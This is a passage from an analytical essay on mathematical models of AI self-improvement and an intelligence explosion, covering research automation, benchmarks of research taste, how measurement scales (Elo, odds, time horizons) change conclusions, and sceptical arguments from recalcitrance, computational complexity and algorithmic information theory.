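As in Roth's model, progress is linear in the engineer's intelligence, but here progress means the AI's percentage growth rate. An engineer of given ability achieves the same percentage improvement every year, however advanced the AI is. The paper therefore assumes that gains multiply and never get harder to find, the case that produced p = 2 when each discovery raised intelligence by 10 per cent. A weaker assumption would still lead to a singularity. If gains got harder to find, so that the yearly increase in A under a human engineer grew only with the square root of A, replacing the engineer with the AI would give p = 1.5. If that increase did not grow with A at all, the replacement would give p = 1, and growth would only be exponential.

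The paper also includes a much weaker link, in which the growth rate depends on the logarithm of the engineer's intelligence. Doubling the growth rate then requires squaring the engineer's intelligence. There is no singularity, but growth is still super-exponential. Suppose the AI's intelligence has just reached 100 and is growing at the paper's initial rate. Human engineers would take ten more years to raise it to 10,000. If the AI did the engineering, the AI would take about seven years with the logarithmic link and just over two with the linear one.

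Past growth cannot show which link is right. The paper points out that any link can fit the observed growth rate, given some value of k, as long as the engineer is human. The choice of link affects growth visibly only when AI starts to contribute to the engineering.

### The work that only people can do

That contribution may not grow smoothly with intelligence. In a comment on Roth's post, one reader proposed a model in which people must still do a share q of all research work and AI does the rest C times as fast. If people working alone produce one unit of research a year, a unit now takes q + (1 − q)/C years, and the output per year is

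1/(q + (1 − q)/C)

Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law. With C = 1,000, it gives these results:

| Share of work that people must do | Research output compared with people alone |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times |
| 10% | 9.9 times |
| 1% | 91 times |
| 0.1% | 500 times |
| 0 | 1,000 times |

An AI that can do 99 per cent of the work raises output to 91 times the human level, while one that can do all of it raises output to 1,000 times that level. If the human share of the work falls by ten percentage points a year, going from the first to the second takes about five weeks. A very small gain in ability would then produce an enormous gain in research. The commenter stressed that this jump does not depend on f, the function Roth had concentrated on.

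The jump depends on the human share reaching zero at a steady pace. The commenter also gave the opposing argument, that the last tenth of a job often takes nine-tenths of the effort. If the human share after t years is 1/t, output is about 10 times the human level after ten years and 91 times after a century, with no jump. Even if the jump happens, output levels off at C, so there is one large increase in speed. Further acceleration would require C to keep rising, and then the diminishing returns in f would matter again.

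### Discoveries out of reach

The commenter's model assumes that research consists of tasks that someone must repeat for every new advance. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) instead treats research as a stock of discoveries that differ in difficulty, like apples at different heights on a tree. People can reach every apple, while AI agents search faster and more cheaply but can reach only those below a certain height, which rises as AI improves.

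Let h be the fraction of apples within the robot's reach, H the money spent on people and M the money spent on agents. If agents search three times as fast for the same money, the fraction of apples left on the tree is

h × e^(−H − 3M) + (1 − h) × e^(−H)

The first term counts the low apples, which people and robots can both pick, and the second counts the high ones, which only people can pick. The table assumes a robot that can reach 60 per cent of the apples and compares spending everything on people with spending everything on agents.

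| Money spent | Apples picked by people alone | Apples picked by agents alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 33% | 42% |
| 0.78 | 54% | 54% |
| 1.56 | 79% | 59% |
| 3.12 | 96% | 60% |

The agents pick more apples than people at first, but the two harvests are equal at a spending level of 0.78. Doubling the spending from there adds 25 percentage points to the people's harvest and only 5 to the agents'. Cunningham and Shetty write that "two agents are not as good as two humans". No fixed ratio of research to intelligence, and no fixed value of b, can describe these agents, because the value of their work depends on which apples are left. Agents add fewer apples on a tree that people have already picked than on a fresh one, because some of the low apples are gone. The total harvest is still larger, because people have also taken some of the high ones. On a tree that other agents have picked thoroughly,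 agents add almost nothing.

Writing in spring 2026, Cunningham and Shetty found this pattern in the optimisation of small language models. Over about two days, an agent run by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried around 700 changes to his training code and kept about 20, which together cut training time by about 11 per cent. Most were adjustments to existing settings. In a public contest to train a small model as fast as possible, two AI contributions cut training time by about 1 per cent each, while Muon, a new training method devised by people, had cut it by 21 per cent.

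If the pattern holds, each new AI model brings a burst of progress that fades once the model has made the discoveries it is capable of. Afterwards, people make progress at the same percentage rate as before, from a better starting point. Frequent releases could make the series of bursts look like smooth growth.

Self-improvement can still accelerate, because the apples here are discoveries that make the next robot taller. Suppose the robot grows by 10 centimetres, which brings 30 new apples within reach, and each apple adds half a centimetre to its successor. The successor is 15 centimetres taller, and with the same density of apples the next gain is 22.5 centimetres. If the first 10 centimetres had brought only 15 apples within reach, the gains would have shrunk to 7.5 and then 5.6 centimetres. The gains grow when the number of new apples per centimetre, multiplied by the centimetres gained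 per apple, exceeds 1.

Cunningham and Shetty call this the condition for explosive growth, but super-exponential growth requires more. With evenly spread apples, the gains rise by a constant factor per generation, so the robot's height eventually grows exponentially. For the percentage growth rate to keep rising, the apples must get denser towards the top or the generations must get shorter. Tadepalli notes that the model also treats AI labour as abundant, a simplification that leaves out how many agents a given stock of chips can run.

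### Measuring research judgement

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured part of what makes one researcher better than another. They define research taste as the ability to choose interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results, and they tested the last two. Their eight tasks were open-ended AI research problems, such as selecting training data or training a language model. The AI under test described each experiment in words, and a separate coding agent, the same in every run, carried it out on a single chip. Each run could use up to 40 hours of chip time.

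The researchers also recruited 24 human experts, at least two per task, who had the same coding agent and budget. The best expert attempt on each task became the standard. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest of the 20 models tested, was 2.3 times as efficient with chip time as that standard (95 per cent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). This efficiency had doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every 3 months since.

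Everyone had one chip and the same coding agent, so the gain came from getting more out of each hour of experiments, not from running more experiments in parallel or writing code faster. A model of research that includes only the number of copies and their speed leaves out this gain.

However, the result does not refute a fixed ratio. The budget covered chip time but not the AI's own thinking, so a model could do better by thinking longer between experiments. When Jaffe and Sherburn made the older Claude Opus 5.0 do this, its efficiency rose by an estimated 38 per cent, though the confidence interval includes zero. Its efficiency was then statistically indistinguishable from that of Opus 5.5, but its total cost was 42 per cent higher. More work by a weaker researcher may have made up for lower quality here, although Tadepalli's example of the students and Radford suggests that this should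 not always be possible.

The test also provides little evidence about the ideas that are hardest to find. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI classify 540 of the models' final submissions and found none with a component that was new to the literature. About 1,600 further experiments from the best runs contained none either. The human experts invented nothing new in their submissions, so the tasks may not have required it. The models were getting much quicker at reaching a given standard, but the quality of their final results, regardless of the chip time used, doubled only every 14.6 months and showed no acceleration.

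Real research also lacks the quick, reliable scores that the tasks provided. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by about half, although the drop was not statistically significant with so few tasks. *Asking the right question is key to AI discovery* (Cang, 2026) shows that AI systems can choose experiments poorly. Cang gave two frontier systems starting data that left out a narrow peak, and both looked in the region of the peak less often than a random search would have. One of them tended to choose experiments where its current theories disagreed. Its theories agreed about the gap in the data, so it missed the peak in all 32 trials. A thousand copies following the same rule would probably have missed it too.

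Jaffe and Sherburn worked out what their trend would imply for two models of self-improvement. In the AI Futures Model, which forecasts AI progress, it raised the share of simulations in which improving taste alone leads to a singularity from 51 to 88 per cent. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues had found the feedback loops in their own model too weak to sustain an acceleration. Better taste would make algorithmic progress in that model self-sustaining for most of the plausible range of one key parameter, but only if AI did all the research. Jaffe and Sherburn call both calculations naive extrapolations because both assume that taste improves as fast in frontier research as in small tasks on one chip.

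None of this gives a value for b, because estimating b requires a measure of intelligence to compare with research output. The closest measure in the study is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which scores general capability. Efficiency with chip time has doubled with every 4.6 points on the index since December 2025, compared with every 15.7 points before. If each point is an equal unit of intelligence, efficiency grows exponentially with intelligence and eventually outgrows any power I^b. But nothing in the data requires that assumption.

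## How the scale of measurement changes the answer

A model that puts a number on intelligence needs a scale. People can agree on which of two AI systems is more intelligent but disagree about how much more, and whether growth counts as linear or exponential depends on the scale they use. The clearest example is a well-known argument about chess.

### Felten's argument from chess

In January 2018 the computer scientist Ed Felten published a series of sceptical posts on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. In the first, *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, he dismissed a literal singularity, arguing that virtually nothing in nature or society grows faster than exponentially. Paul Christiano objected in a comment that the human population had done so.

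In the next CITP post, Felten used chess to argue that even exponential growth might be too much to expect. The difference between two chess players' Elo ratings predicts the result of a match. A player rated 100 points above an opponent is expected to score 64 per cent of the points, with a draw counting as half a point each. The ratings of the best programs had risen in a nearly straight line for more than 30 years, by about 50 points a year. Over the same period, computing power and the performance of algorithms had both grown exponentially. Felten concluded that these exponential improvements had produced only linear improvement in playing skill.

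He then supposed that designing machines is like playing chess. To gain a fixed amount of design performance, a machine's intelligence I would have to be multiplied by a fixed factor, so performance would rise with the logarithm of I:

dI/dt = k log I

Under this equation, intelligence at a late time T grows roughly as T log T, which is barely faster than linear.

Felten wrote that "we can't know for sure" whether machine design works this way. He found it very plausible, based on computational complexity theory, which studies how much computation problems require. He also thought that the possibility alone cast doubt on Good's "unquestionably" and put the burden of proof on those who believe in an intelligence explosion. He was right about Good, but the chess record was also meant to make slow growth plausible, and the choice of scale matters to that argument.

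### Ratings and odds

An Elo rating is a logarithm. If one player is rated D points above another, the odds in the stronger player's favour are

10^(D/400)

A lead of 50 points gives odds of 1.33 to 1. A program that gains 50 points a year therefore improves its odds against any fixed opponent by 33 per cent a year. The table compares such a program with its original version as it improves.

| Years | Elo points gained | Odds against the original version | Share of points won |
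|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 500 | 18 to 1 | 94.7% |
| 20 | 1,000 | 316 to 1 | 99.7% |
| 30 | 1,500 | 5,623 to 1 | 99.98% |

Measured on the same games, progress in computer chess is linear in Elo points, exponential in odds and almost at a standstill in the share of points won. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord considers it unclear whether "exponential" or "linear" better describes this progress.

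Some of Felten's readers had raised the same objection, and he answered it in CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018). He accepted that anyone can turn a linear measure into an exponential one, or the reverse, and that a rating based on odds would make the same predictions as Elo. But he argued that Elo is the natural measure of chess skill. Arpad Elo proposed it long before the debate about AI, chess officials adopted it, and the US Chess Federation divides players into classes 200 points wide.

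That is a reasonable defence of Elo as a way to classify human players, but it gives no reason to think that a machine's speed at designing other machines rises in step with its Elo points rather than its odds. In Felten's equation, design performance is the speed at which I rises, so choosing a scale for I also sets the scale for performance. Only evidence about machine design can show how that speed depends on I.

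If we use chess as a guide, the odds of winning are as good a measure of strength as ratings. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) found in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* that chess programs with ten times the computing power were rated 242 points higher. That multiplies the odds of winning by about four, so the odds rise roughly in proportion to computing power raised to the power 0.6. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained AI systems to play the board game Hex and found that a player with twice its opponent's computing power wins about two-thirds of the games. Those are odds of 2 to 1, so in Hex the odds rise roughly in proportion to computing power.

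The next table puts each relationship into Felten's feedback loop. I and the speed at which it rises both start at 1.

| Design performance behaves like | Speed of progress | I at t = 10 | I at t = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elo ratings | 1 + ln I | 35 | about 620 |
| Odds in chess | I^0.6 | 56 | about 10,800 |
| Odds in Hex | I | about 22,000 | about 2.7 × 10^43 |

Jones's two-thirds figure is a rounded rule of thumb. His fitted slope of about 500 Elo points for each tenfold increase in computing power implies an exponent of 1.25, which would produce a singularity at t = 4. None of these results is a forecast, because board games are not AI research. But the chess record fits the first two rows equally well, so it gives no reason to prefer the slower one.

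Thompson and colleagues presented their result as a departure from the power laws that economists usually assume, since exponentially more computing power brought only linear gains. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a later paper that Neil Thompson co-wrote, describes the chess and Go results differently. It points out that a straight line in Elo against the logarithm of computing power is a power law when strength is measured by the odds of winning.

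One of Felten's readers, Sami Liedes, went further and argued that players can only be put in order, so any number attached to them is arbitrary. Felten replied that this was arguably correct for chess, but that many other tasks have a clear natural measure, such as the error rate in image recognition. Even then, whether progress seems to be slowing depends on how the error rate is expressed. If a system's error rate falls from 10 per cent to 5 and then to 2.5, its accuracy rises from 90 per cent to 95 and then 97.5, so the gains shrink. But the number of images it handles per mistake doubles each time, from 10 to 20 to 40.

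### What survives a change of scale

Some features of growth are the same on every reasonable scale. To find them, Ord compares a measure A with its logarithm, B = log A. The speed at which B rises is the percentage growth rate of A:

dB/dt = (dA/dt)/A

If A grows exponentially, its percentage growth rate is constant and B grows linearly.

Switching to a logarithmic scale can also remove super-exponential growth. Suppose A grows by about 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the one after. If the pattern continues, A grows roughly as e^(0.05t²). Its logarithm is 0.05t², which has a percentage growth rate of 2/t that falls every month. Someone measuring the logarithm would therefore see slower-than-exponential growth where someone measuring A would see an accelerating explosion.

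Percentage growth rates also require a scale with a meaningful zero, which Elo lacks. Jones set perfect play at zero, so his weaker players have negative ratings, and percentage growth is meaningless for a negative rating.

A finite-time singularity remains when A is measured on a logarithmic scale. If p = 2 and k = 1 in the growth equation, and A starts at 1, then A is 1/(1 − t) and its natural logarithm is −ln(1 − t). Both go to infinity as t approaches 1.

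| Time | A | Logarithm of A |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 2.3 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 4.6 |
| 0.999999 | 1,000,000 | 13.8 |
| 1 | none | none |

The logarithm also passes every finite level before t = 1, although it grows so slowly that it hardly looks explosive. Ord calls two measures "similar" if neither can grow without bound unless the other does, so whenever one has a singularity, the other has one at the same moment.

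The growth exponent p lies between these cases. If B is A raised to some positive power m, the new exponent is

1 + (p − 1)/m

Squaring the measure turns p = 1/2 into 3/4 and p = 2 into 3/2, but it never moves p from one side of 1 to the other. That is why measuring accumulated research always gave the same answer about a singularity as measuring intelligence in the models where one was a fixed power of the other. Taking logarithms or exponentials changes p more drastically and can turn p = 0 into p = 1.

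A fixed speed-up depends even less on the choice of capability scale than a singularity does, because it concerns the time axis. If AI makes research ten times as fast, every measure of capability goes through ten years of changes in one year. People therefore need to agree on a unit of intelligence before asking whether its growth is super-exponential, but not before asking whether AI has compressed a decade of progress into a year.

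Some quantities have a natural scale. Population is a count of people, so its rising growth rate was not an artefact of the units. Algorithmic efficiency also has a natural scale, since halving the computation a task needs means the same in any unit. Models of self-improvement that track efficiency therefore avoid much of the ambiguity, but, as Ord notes, they describe an explosion in efficiency, or in the amount of AI labour, rather than in intelligence itself. Even unlimited computing power might not make an AI better than people at work whose quality nobody can grade automatically.

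### An infinity that only means perfection

Two measures of the same ability can differ. Engineers often describe a machine by its mean time between failures, the average time it runs before something goes wrong. Suppose an AI fails at 10 per cent of its tasks, and this error rate falls by one percentage point a month.

| Month | Reliability | Average number of tasks per failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10 |
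| 5 | 95% | 20 |
| 9 | 99% | 100 |
| 9.9 | 99.9% | 1,000 |
| 10 | 100% | infinite |

The number of tasks per failure follows the growth equation with p = 2 and has a singularity at month 10. Reliability rises in a straight line to 100 per cent, and nothing strange happens to the AI. Ord compares this to a coordinate singularity in physics, an infinity that comes from how a thing is measured rather than from the thing itself. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole had an infinity at the event horizon, and physicists took decades to establish that it came only from his choice of coordinates.

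The same problem affects one of the best-known measures of AI progress, the time horizon reported by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. An AI's time horizon is the length of task it completes in half of its attempts, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. Time horizons have grown roughly exponentially for years, and many people treat them as a measure of general capability.

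Fogelson and colleagues describe a simple mechanism that would produce such growth. Suppose a task consists of n steps, each with the same small chance ε of failure, and one failure ruins the task. The AI then has an even chance of success when

n = ln(0.5)/ln(1 − ε) ≈ 0.69/ε

With a 1 per cent chance of failure at each step, the AI can manage about 69 steps. With a 0.1 per cent chance, it can manage about 693. If each step takes a person one minute, raising the success rate on a single step from 99 to 99.9 per cent extends the horizon from a little over an hour to more than 11 hours.

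Which measure matters depends on what people want from the AI. Fogelson and colleagues imagine two software engineers who use coding agents. One checks the agent's code every few hours and wants it to be right, so she gains little from further improvement once the success rate is near 100 per cent. The other wants to hand over the longest possible task, so he benefits from every further reduction in errors.

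In a note on the limits of its time-horizon measure, METR (2026) accepts that there is a good argument that artificial general intelligence would have an infinite time horizon. The horizon is the task length beyond which an AI's success rate drops below half, and such an AI would succeed at least half the time at any task people can do, however long. The horizon would therefore have to start growing faster than exponentially at some point before such an AI arrived. METR adds that one prominent forecasting model is highly sensitive to exactly how much faster, and that there is little data on this.

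But an infinite horizon does not imply infinite intelligence. Ord points out that an AI with one could still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning, and that another AI might solve much harder problems with much less computation. The horizon also measures the length of the tasks an AI can finish, not how fast it works, so a longer horizon doesn't necessarily shorten the time between one AI and the next. A sudden upward bend in METR's graph would therefore be weak evidence for an intelligence explosion, just as the straight line in chess is weak evidence against one.

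### Disproofs that rest on the scale

The philosopher David Thorstad makes a broader version of Felten's argument. *Against the singularity hypothesis* gives five reasons for doubt, one of which is that intelligence grows less than proportionally with computing power. Thorstad's main evidence comes from Thompson and colleagues, who also studied Go, weather forecasts, protein folding and the search for oil. Ten times the computing power went with 246 more Elo points in Go, three-day weather forecasts that were more accurate by a third of a degree, and 6.7 more points on a 100-point scale for protein folding. Thorstad infers that intelligence could grow exponentially only if computing power grew super-exponentially.

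If we measure chess skill by the odds of winning, the first part of his claim still holds, because the odds grow less than proportionally with computing power, with an exponent of 0.6. But the inference fails, because if computing power doubles every year, the odds are multiplied by 2^0.6, which is exponential growth of 52 per cent a year.

Thorstad anticipated the objection that these measures correlate only imperfectly with intelligence. He invited his opponents to supply others that show consistent exponential increases, and wrote that no plausible ones had appeared. The odds of winning are one such measure. A protein score that stops at 100 could not keep increasing exponentially, however good the programs became.

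Thorstad's argument is stronger when he asks believers in an intelligence explosion what they mean by intelligence. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose about 33 million times between 1972 and 2022, and he doubts that computers became 33 million times as intelligent. He argues that anyone who uses such a scale has to explain why a proportional increase in the ability to design AI should follow. Sceptics who prefer Elo likewise have to explain why it should not. His other four reasons for doubt, which include the growing difficulty of finding ideas, do not depend on this argument.

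Chollet's model of a stagnating AI has the same weakness, because he never tied its "knowledge" to anything measurable. With g = 1.25, each discovery adds a fifth less knowledge than the one before. If knowledge means reliability, this exactly describes an AI whose discoveries each remove a fifth of its remaining errors. But each discovery also raises the AI's average number of tasks per failure by 25 per cent. Since Chollet's AI ends up making discoveries at a constant rate, that number grows exponentially.

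This objection applies less to Roth's equations and Baumbart's graphs, because both define intelligence by how fast the AI does research, which an observer could in principle measure. Roth's choice of scale mattered only when he described f(x) = x as research without diminishing returns.

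## Upper limits on intelligence and the difficulty of computation

Nothing in the physical world can grow forever, so self-improving AI must eventually reach a limit. Several attempted disproofs of an intelligence explosion start from this fact, or from theorems about problems that no computer can solve quickly. These attempts all depend on how far the limit is above human ability, which is much harder to establish than the limit's existence.

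### Bostrom's equation and rising recalcitrance

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described self-improvement with the equation

dI/dt = O/R

Here, I is the intelligence of a system, O is the effort put into improving it (Bostrom's "optimisation power"), and R is its resistance to improvement ("recalcitrance"). As long as people do all the work, O depends on the size of their team. Once the system contributes to its own improvement, O rises with I.

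Hoffman's *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* describes two cases from Bostrom's book. If recalcitrance is constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, so that R = 1/I, the equation becomes dI/dt = I², whose solution has a singularity. Bostrom's example of falling recalcitrance was the steady doubling of chip performance, though he acknowledged that chip makers seemed to be putting in more and more resources.

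Hoffman adds a case in which recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence. The AI puts more effort into improving itself but meets proportionally greater resistance, so its intelligence grows linearly. More generally, if the AI does nearly all the work and recalcitrance is R = I^m, then dI/dt = I^(1−m). This is the growth equation with p = 1 − m, so choosing a value for m also sets the growth exponent.

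According to Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, Bostrom does not mention the possibility that recalcitrance rises with intelligence. Whether or not Bostrom overlooked it, there is a good reason to expect it, since a system may make the easy discoveries first. Benthall's model also includes an outside team:

dI/dt = (aI + b)/(cI + d)

The team contributes effort b and the AI contributes aI, where I is its intelligence. Recalcitrance starts at d and rises by c for each unit of intelligence. When I is very large, b and d hardly matter, so the speed of progress approaches a/c and growth becomes linear. In that case, Benthall wrote, there would be no intelligence explosion and much less risk of catastrophe.

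Benthall says that the speed approaches this limit from below, but that is true only if b/d, the speed at I = 0, is less than a/c. With a, c and d all equal to 1 and b = 10, progress starts at a speed of 10 and slows towards 1. The AI contributes more and more to its own improvement, but the difficulty of improving it grows proportionally faster. A sceptic could argue more strongly from this case than from the one Benthall described.

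When the speed rises towards its limit, it can increase a lot before levelling off. In the table, a, b and d equal 1, I starts at 0, and only c varies.

| Intelligence | Time with constant recalcitrance (c = 0) | Time with c = 0.01 | Time with c = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 4.6 | 5.6 | 14 |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 17 | 106 |

With c = 0.01, the AI takes only about a fifth longer to reach level 100 than it would with constant recalcitrance, and it eventually improves 100 times as fast as it did at the start. Growth is linear in the long run, as Benthall says, but it is very close to exponential for the first few units of time.

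### The limits of a perfect predictor

Benthall also tried to show that recalcitrance really is high for prediction, which he considers an essential part of intelligence. His predictor follows Bayes' rule:

P(H|D) = P(D|H) × P(H)/P(D)

The rule gives the probability of a hypothesis H given data D. P(H) is the prior, the probability the predictor assigned to H before seeing the data. P(D|H) is the probability of the data if H is true, and P(D) is their overall probability.

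Such a predictor can improve its calculations only until they are perfectly accurate and as fast as its hardware allows. It cannot improve its prior by calculating, because the prior is by definition the set of probabilities it starts with before learning from data. Better data would improve its predictions, and Benthall sets no upper bound on that improvement, but the predictor has to get the data from the world. He concludes that the barriers to improvement through better algorithms alone are too high for an intelligence explosion.

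He showed that such improvement must stop somewhere, which hardly anyone disputes. Perfect accuracy, for instance, is far out of reach. A predictor that is uncertain about 300 yes-or-no questions faces 2^300 (about 2 × 10^90) combinations of answers, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. No computer could check them all, so a real predictor has to approximate, and it may be able to keep improving its approximations for a very long time.

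The hardware limit can be just as far away. Genewein and colleagues report that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a leading image-recognition system from 2012, has fallen by a factor of about three every year. That is a factor of about 59,000 over ten years, all from better algorithms. Researchers were far from the hardware limit throughout that time.

A system that has reached the limit on the quality of its thinking can also still think very fast. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) cites this point from Bostrom in reply to the computer scientist Toby Walsh, who had suggested that intelligence may have a physical upper bound. An AI that thinks a million times as fast as a person would do more than a thousand years of mental work in a day.

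We can see how much the height of a ceiling matters by adding one to the growth equation. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord represents a ceiling by a damping term that is tiny at first and eventually cancels all growth. For p = 2 and a ceiling at K, one such equation is

dA/dt = A² − A³/K

The table shows how long A takes to reach various levels from a start at 1.

| Level of A | No ceiling | Ceiling at 1,000 | Ceiling at 10 |
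|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.501 | 0.581 |
| 5 | 0.800 | 0.802 | 1.020 |
| 9 | 0.889 | 0.891 | 1.328 |
| 500 | 0.998 | 1.005 | never |

A ceiling at 1,000 delays the first doubling by about 0.1 per cent, and even a ceiling at 10 delays it by only 16 per cent. If 1 is the human level, a sceptic needs to show that the ceiling is close to 1. Benthall's limits on accuracy, speed and the prior include no estimate of where it is.

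### The argument from computational complexity

Other sceptics rely on computational complexity theory, in particular on how steeply the work needed to solve a problem can grow with the problem's size. A standard example is the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities. With 20 cities there are about 6 × 10^16 possible trips, and adding one more city multiplies that number by 20. No known method finds the exact answer quickly for every large set of cities.

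Naam's square law came from this way of thinking, and the technologist Nathan Myhrvold drew a broader conclusion from it. Theorists had proved, he wrote, that some mathematical problems will always be challenging or even impossible for computers, so people able to work on such problems need never fear for lack of work. Gwern reconstructs the argument behind these claims roughly as follows:

1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent needs to solve are computationally hard.
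2. Any agent can solve a hard task only when the problem is small.
3. The best agent can therefore solve only slightly larger problems than other agents.
4. Solving a slightly larger problem brings only a slightly greater reward.
5. Slightly greater rewards have only small long-term consequences.
6. If each AI has only small long-term consequences, so do all AIs together.

The conclusion is that even very advanced AI would change little. Gwern accepts that it follows from the premises but considers most of them questionable or false.

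The claim that most tasks are hard usually rests on theorems about exact solutions in the worst case. Typical cases can be much easier, and a nearly perfect answer is often good enough. Gwern reports that people have found the shortest trip through as many as 85,900 cities, and that by 2007 they had found a route through 1,904,711 cities around the world that was within 0.05 per cent of the shortest possible length. Gwern's reconstruction also lists training deep neural networks as a hard task. AI companies do this all the time because they need only a good network, not the best possible one.

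Agents can also change the problem. A warehouse robot that sees poorly can follow lines that someone has painted on the floor.

Even when the worst case applies, complexity theory by design leaves out the speed of any particular machine. The next table shows how much a faster machine can do if the original could handle problems of size 50 at most.

| Work needed for size n | Largest problem at 1,000 times the speed | Largest problem at a million times the speed |
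|---|---|---|
| n | 50,000 | 50 million |
| n² | 1,581 | 50,000 |
| n³ | 500 | 5,000 |
| 2^n | 60 | 70 |

Under a square law like Naam's, a thousandfold gain in speed lets the machine handle problems more than 30 times as large, which is a substantial advantage. If the work doubles with every unit of size, the same gain only raises the largest problem it can handle from, say, 50 units to 60. Gwern's objection is therefore strong against Naam's argument but weak for exact solutions to exponentially hard problems, where the third premise is nearly true.

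But a machine does not need exact solutions to such problems to outperform people. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson, whom Gwern quotes, points out that the same limits plausibly apply to human brains. To take over the world, robots would only need better rules of thumb than the ones evolution gave us.

Small advantages can also have large effects. Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the strongest human chess player ever, had a peak Elo rating of about 2,882. The program Komodo was rated 3,358 in 2016, which gives it an expected score of 94 per cent against him. If we treat that figure as the chance of winning each game, Komodo would win 99.8 per cent of five-game matches. An investor who beats the market by one percentage point a year can become very rich, because the gains compound.

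Gwern similarly uses animal brains to argue that extra neurons can have large consequences despite diminishing returns. A house mouse has about 71 million neurons, a cat 760 million and a human 86 billion. A cat has about 11 times as many neurons as a mouse but doesn't seem 11 times as clever, so the returns to extra neurons probably diminish. Yet humans, with 113 times as many neurons as cats, have remade the planet and been to the Moon.

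AI has also advanced beyond the examples that sceptics gave. Myhrvold named chess and Go as AI's most impressive achievements, and mathematics as an area where people would continue to have work. Gwern notes that chess and Go are hard in the same sense that was supposed to keep AI from taking over mathematics. AI has since proved that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe moving fluids, can become infinite in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. The other results that Genewein and colleagues list include a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about the limits of quantum computers. That proof is written in the language of the proof checker Lean.

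These results do not contradict complexity theory. Finding a proof is intractable for mathematical statements in general, but mathematicians are interested in only a tiny selection of them. Some of the barriers are also conjectures. Genewein and colleagues mention that AI has produced candidate refutations of the exponential time hypothesis, the assumption that certain logic puzzles take exponential time in the worst case. If one of these refutations is correct, the last row of the table no longer applies to those puzzles.

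Naam had pointed out that some cases of protein folding are exponentially hard to compute. AlphaFold 2, from Google DeepMind, avoids most of that computation. It predicts a protein's shape using patterns it learned from shapes that biologists had already measured, without simulating how the protein folds.

### Self-improvement without outside information

Another disproof concerns programs that, unlike AlphaFold, get no information from outside. In *Is there a model for RSI?*, Mahoney (2008) asked a mailing list for a model of recursive self-improvement (RSI) in which agents have to work out for themselves how to improve. He later supplied his own definition and theorem, which Yampolskiy summarises in *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI*.

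In Mahoney's definition, a goal is a function that gives every possible output a score. Roughly, one program improves on another if it gets a higher score in the same number of computing steps. A self-improving program P₁ writes a better program P₂, which writes a better program P₃, and so on without end, all with the same goal.

The theorem limits the programs' algorithmic complexity. The algorithmic complexity of a program is the length of the shortest description from which a computer could produce it. To produce Pₙ, the nth program in the series, a computer needs only P₁ and the number n, because it can run P₁, then run the program that P₁ writes, and continue until it reaches Pₙ. It takes about log₂ n binary digits to write down n, so the complexity of Pₙ is at most about

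complexity of P₁ + log₂ n + a constant

A million rounds of self-improvement thus add about 20 bits, less than a computer uses to store three letters. Yampolskiy concludes that such a program could gain very little knowledge in practice.

The theorem is sound, but algorithmic complexity doesn't measure how long a program takes to run. As *contra anton on kolmogorov complexity and recursive self* points out, a program can improve by finding faster ways to do what it could already do in principle. AlphaZero, another DeepMind program, started with little more than the rules of chess and Go, and went from playing randomly to being stronger than any human by playing against itself. Its trained network contains millions of numbers, but anyone with the original code and the same random numbers could regenerate it, so AlphaZero's algorithmic complexity hardly rose during training.

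Complexity can also rise without improvement. McCabe (2008), in *Re: Is there a model for RSI?*, quotes Peter de Blanc's example of a machine that copies itself and adds one to a model number stored in its memory. Its descendants are all different, and only finitely many machines can have a complexity below any given level, so some descendants must be more complex than the original, even though they can do nothing new. *Complexity and Intelligence* adds that the fastest way to make an organism more complex in this sense is to change it at random, because a purposeful change can be described briefly by its purpose.

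Yampolskiy neglects time in the same way in a proof by contradiction. Suppose a program cannot solve some problem but rewrites itself into one that can. The rewriting could count as part of the original program's solution, so the original could solve the problem after all. However, this only means that the original could solve it eventually. A program that needs a thousand years to turn itself into one that solves the problem in a minute has still improved enormously.

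The theorem also does not cover most of what AI companies do. *Re: A model of RSI* (Denis, 2008) quotes a message in which Mahoney explained that his kind of self-improvement uses no external information that was not available at the start, so he did not count machine learning or human education. If each new program also takes in data, the data must be added to the description, and the limit rises by up to one bit for every bit of data. An ordinary photograph can take up more than ten million bits, compared with the 20 bits from a million rounds of self-improvement without new data.

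Sceptics can still draw the narrower conclusion that an AI cannot answer every question by rewriting its own code. If everything it knows is compatible with two different outcomes of an experiment, it has to run the experiment or find someone who has to learn which one is right. But an AI may gain a great deal by using existing information better before it needs new experiments.

Yampolskiy lists further obstacles. Rice's theorem implies that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it has an interesting property such as being very intelligent. Löb's theorem implies that a consistent, sufficiently powerful formal system cannot prove its own soundness, so an AI might be unable to prove that its successor will keep its goals. These results rule out certain guarantees, but an AI could still test a successor on many tasks, as AI companies already do. Such tests can miss faults that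 a proof would exclude.

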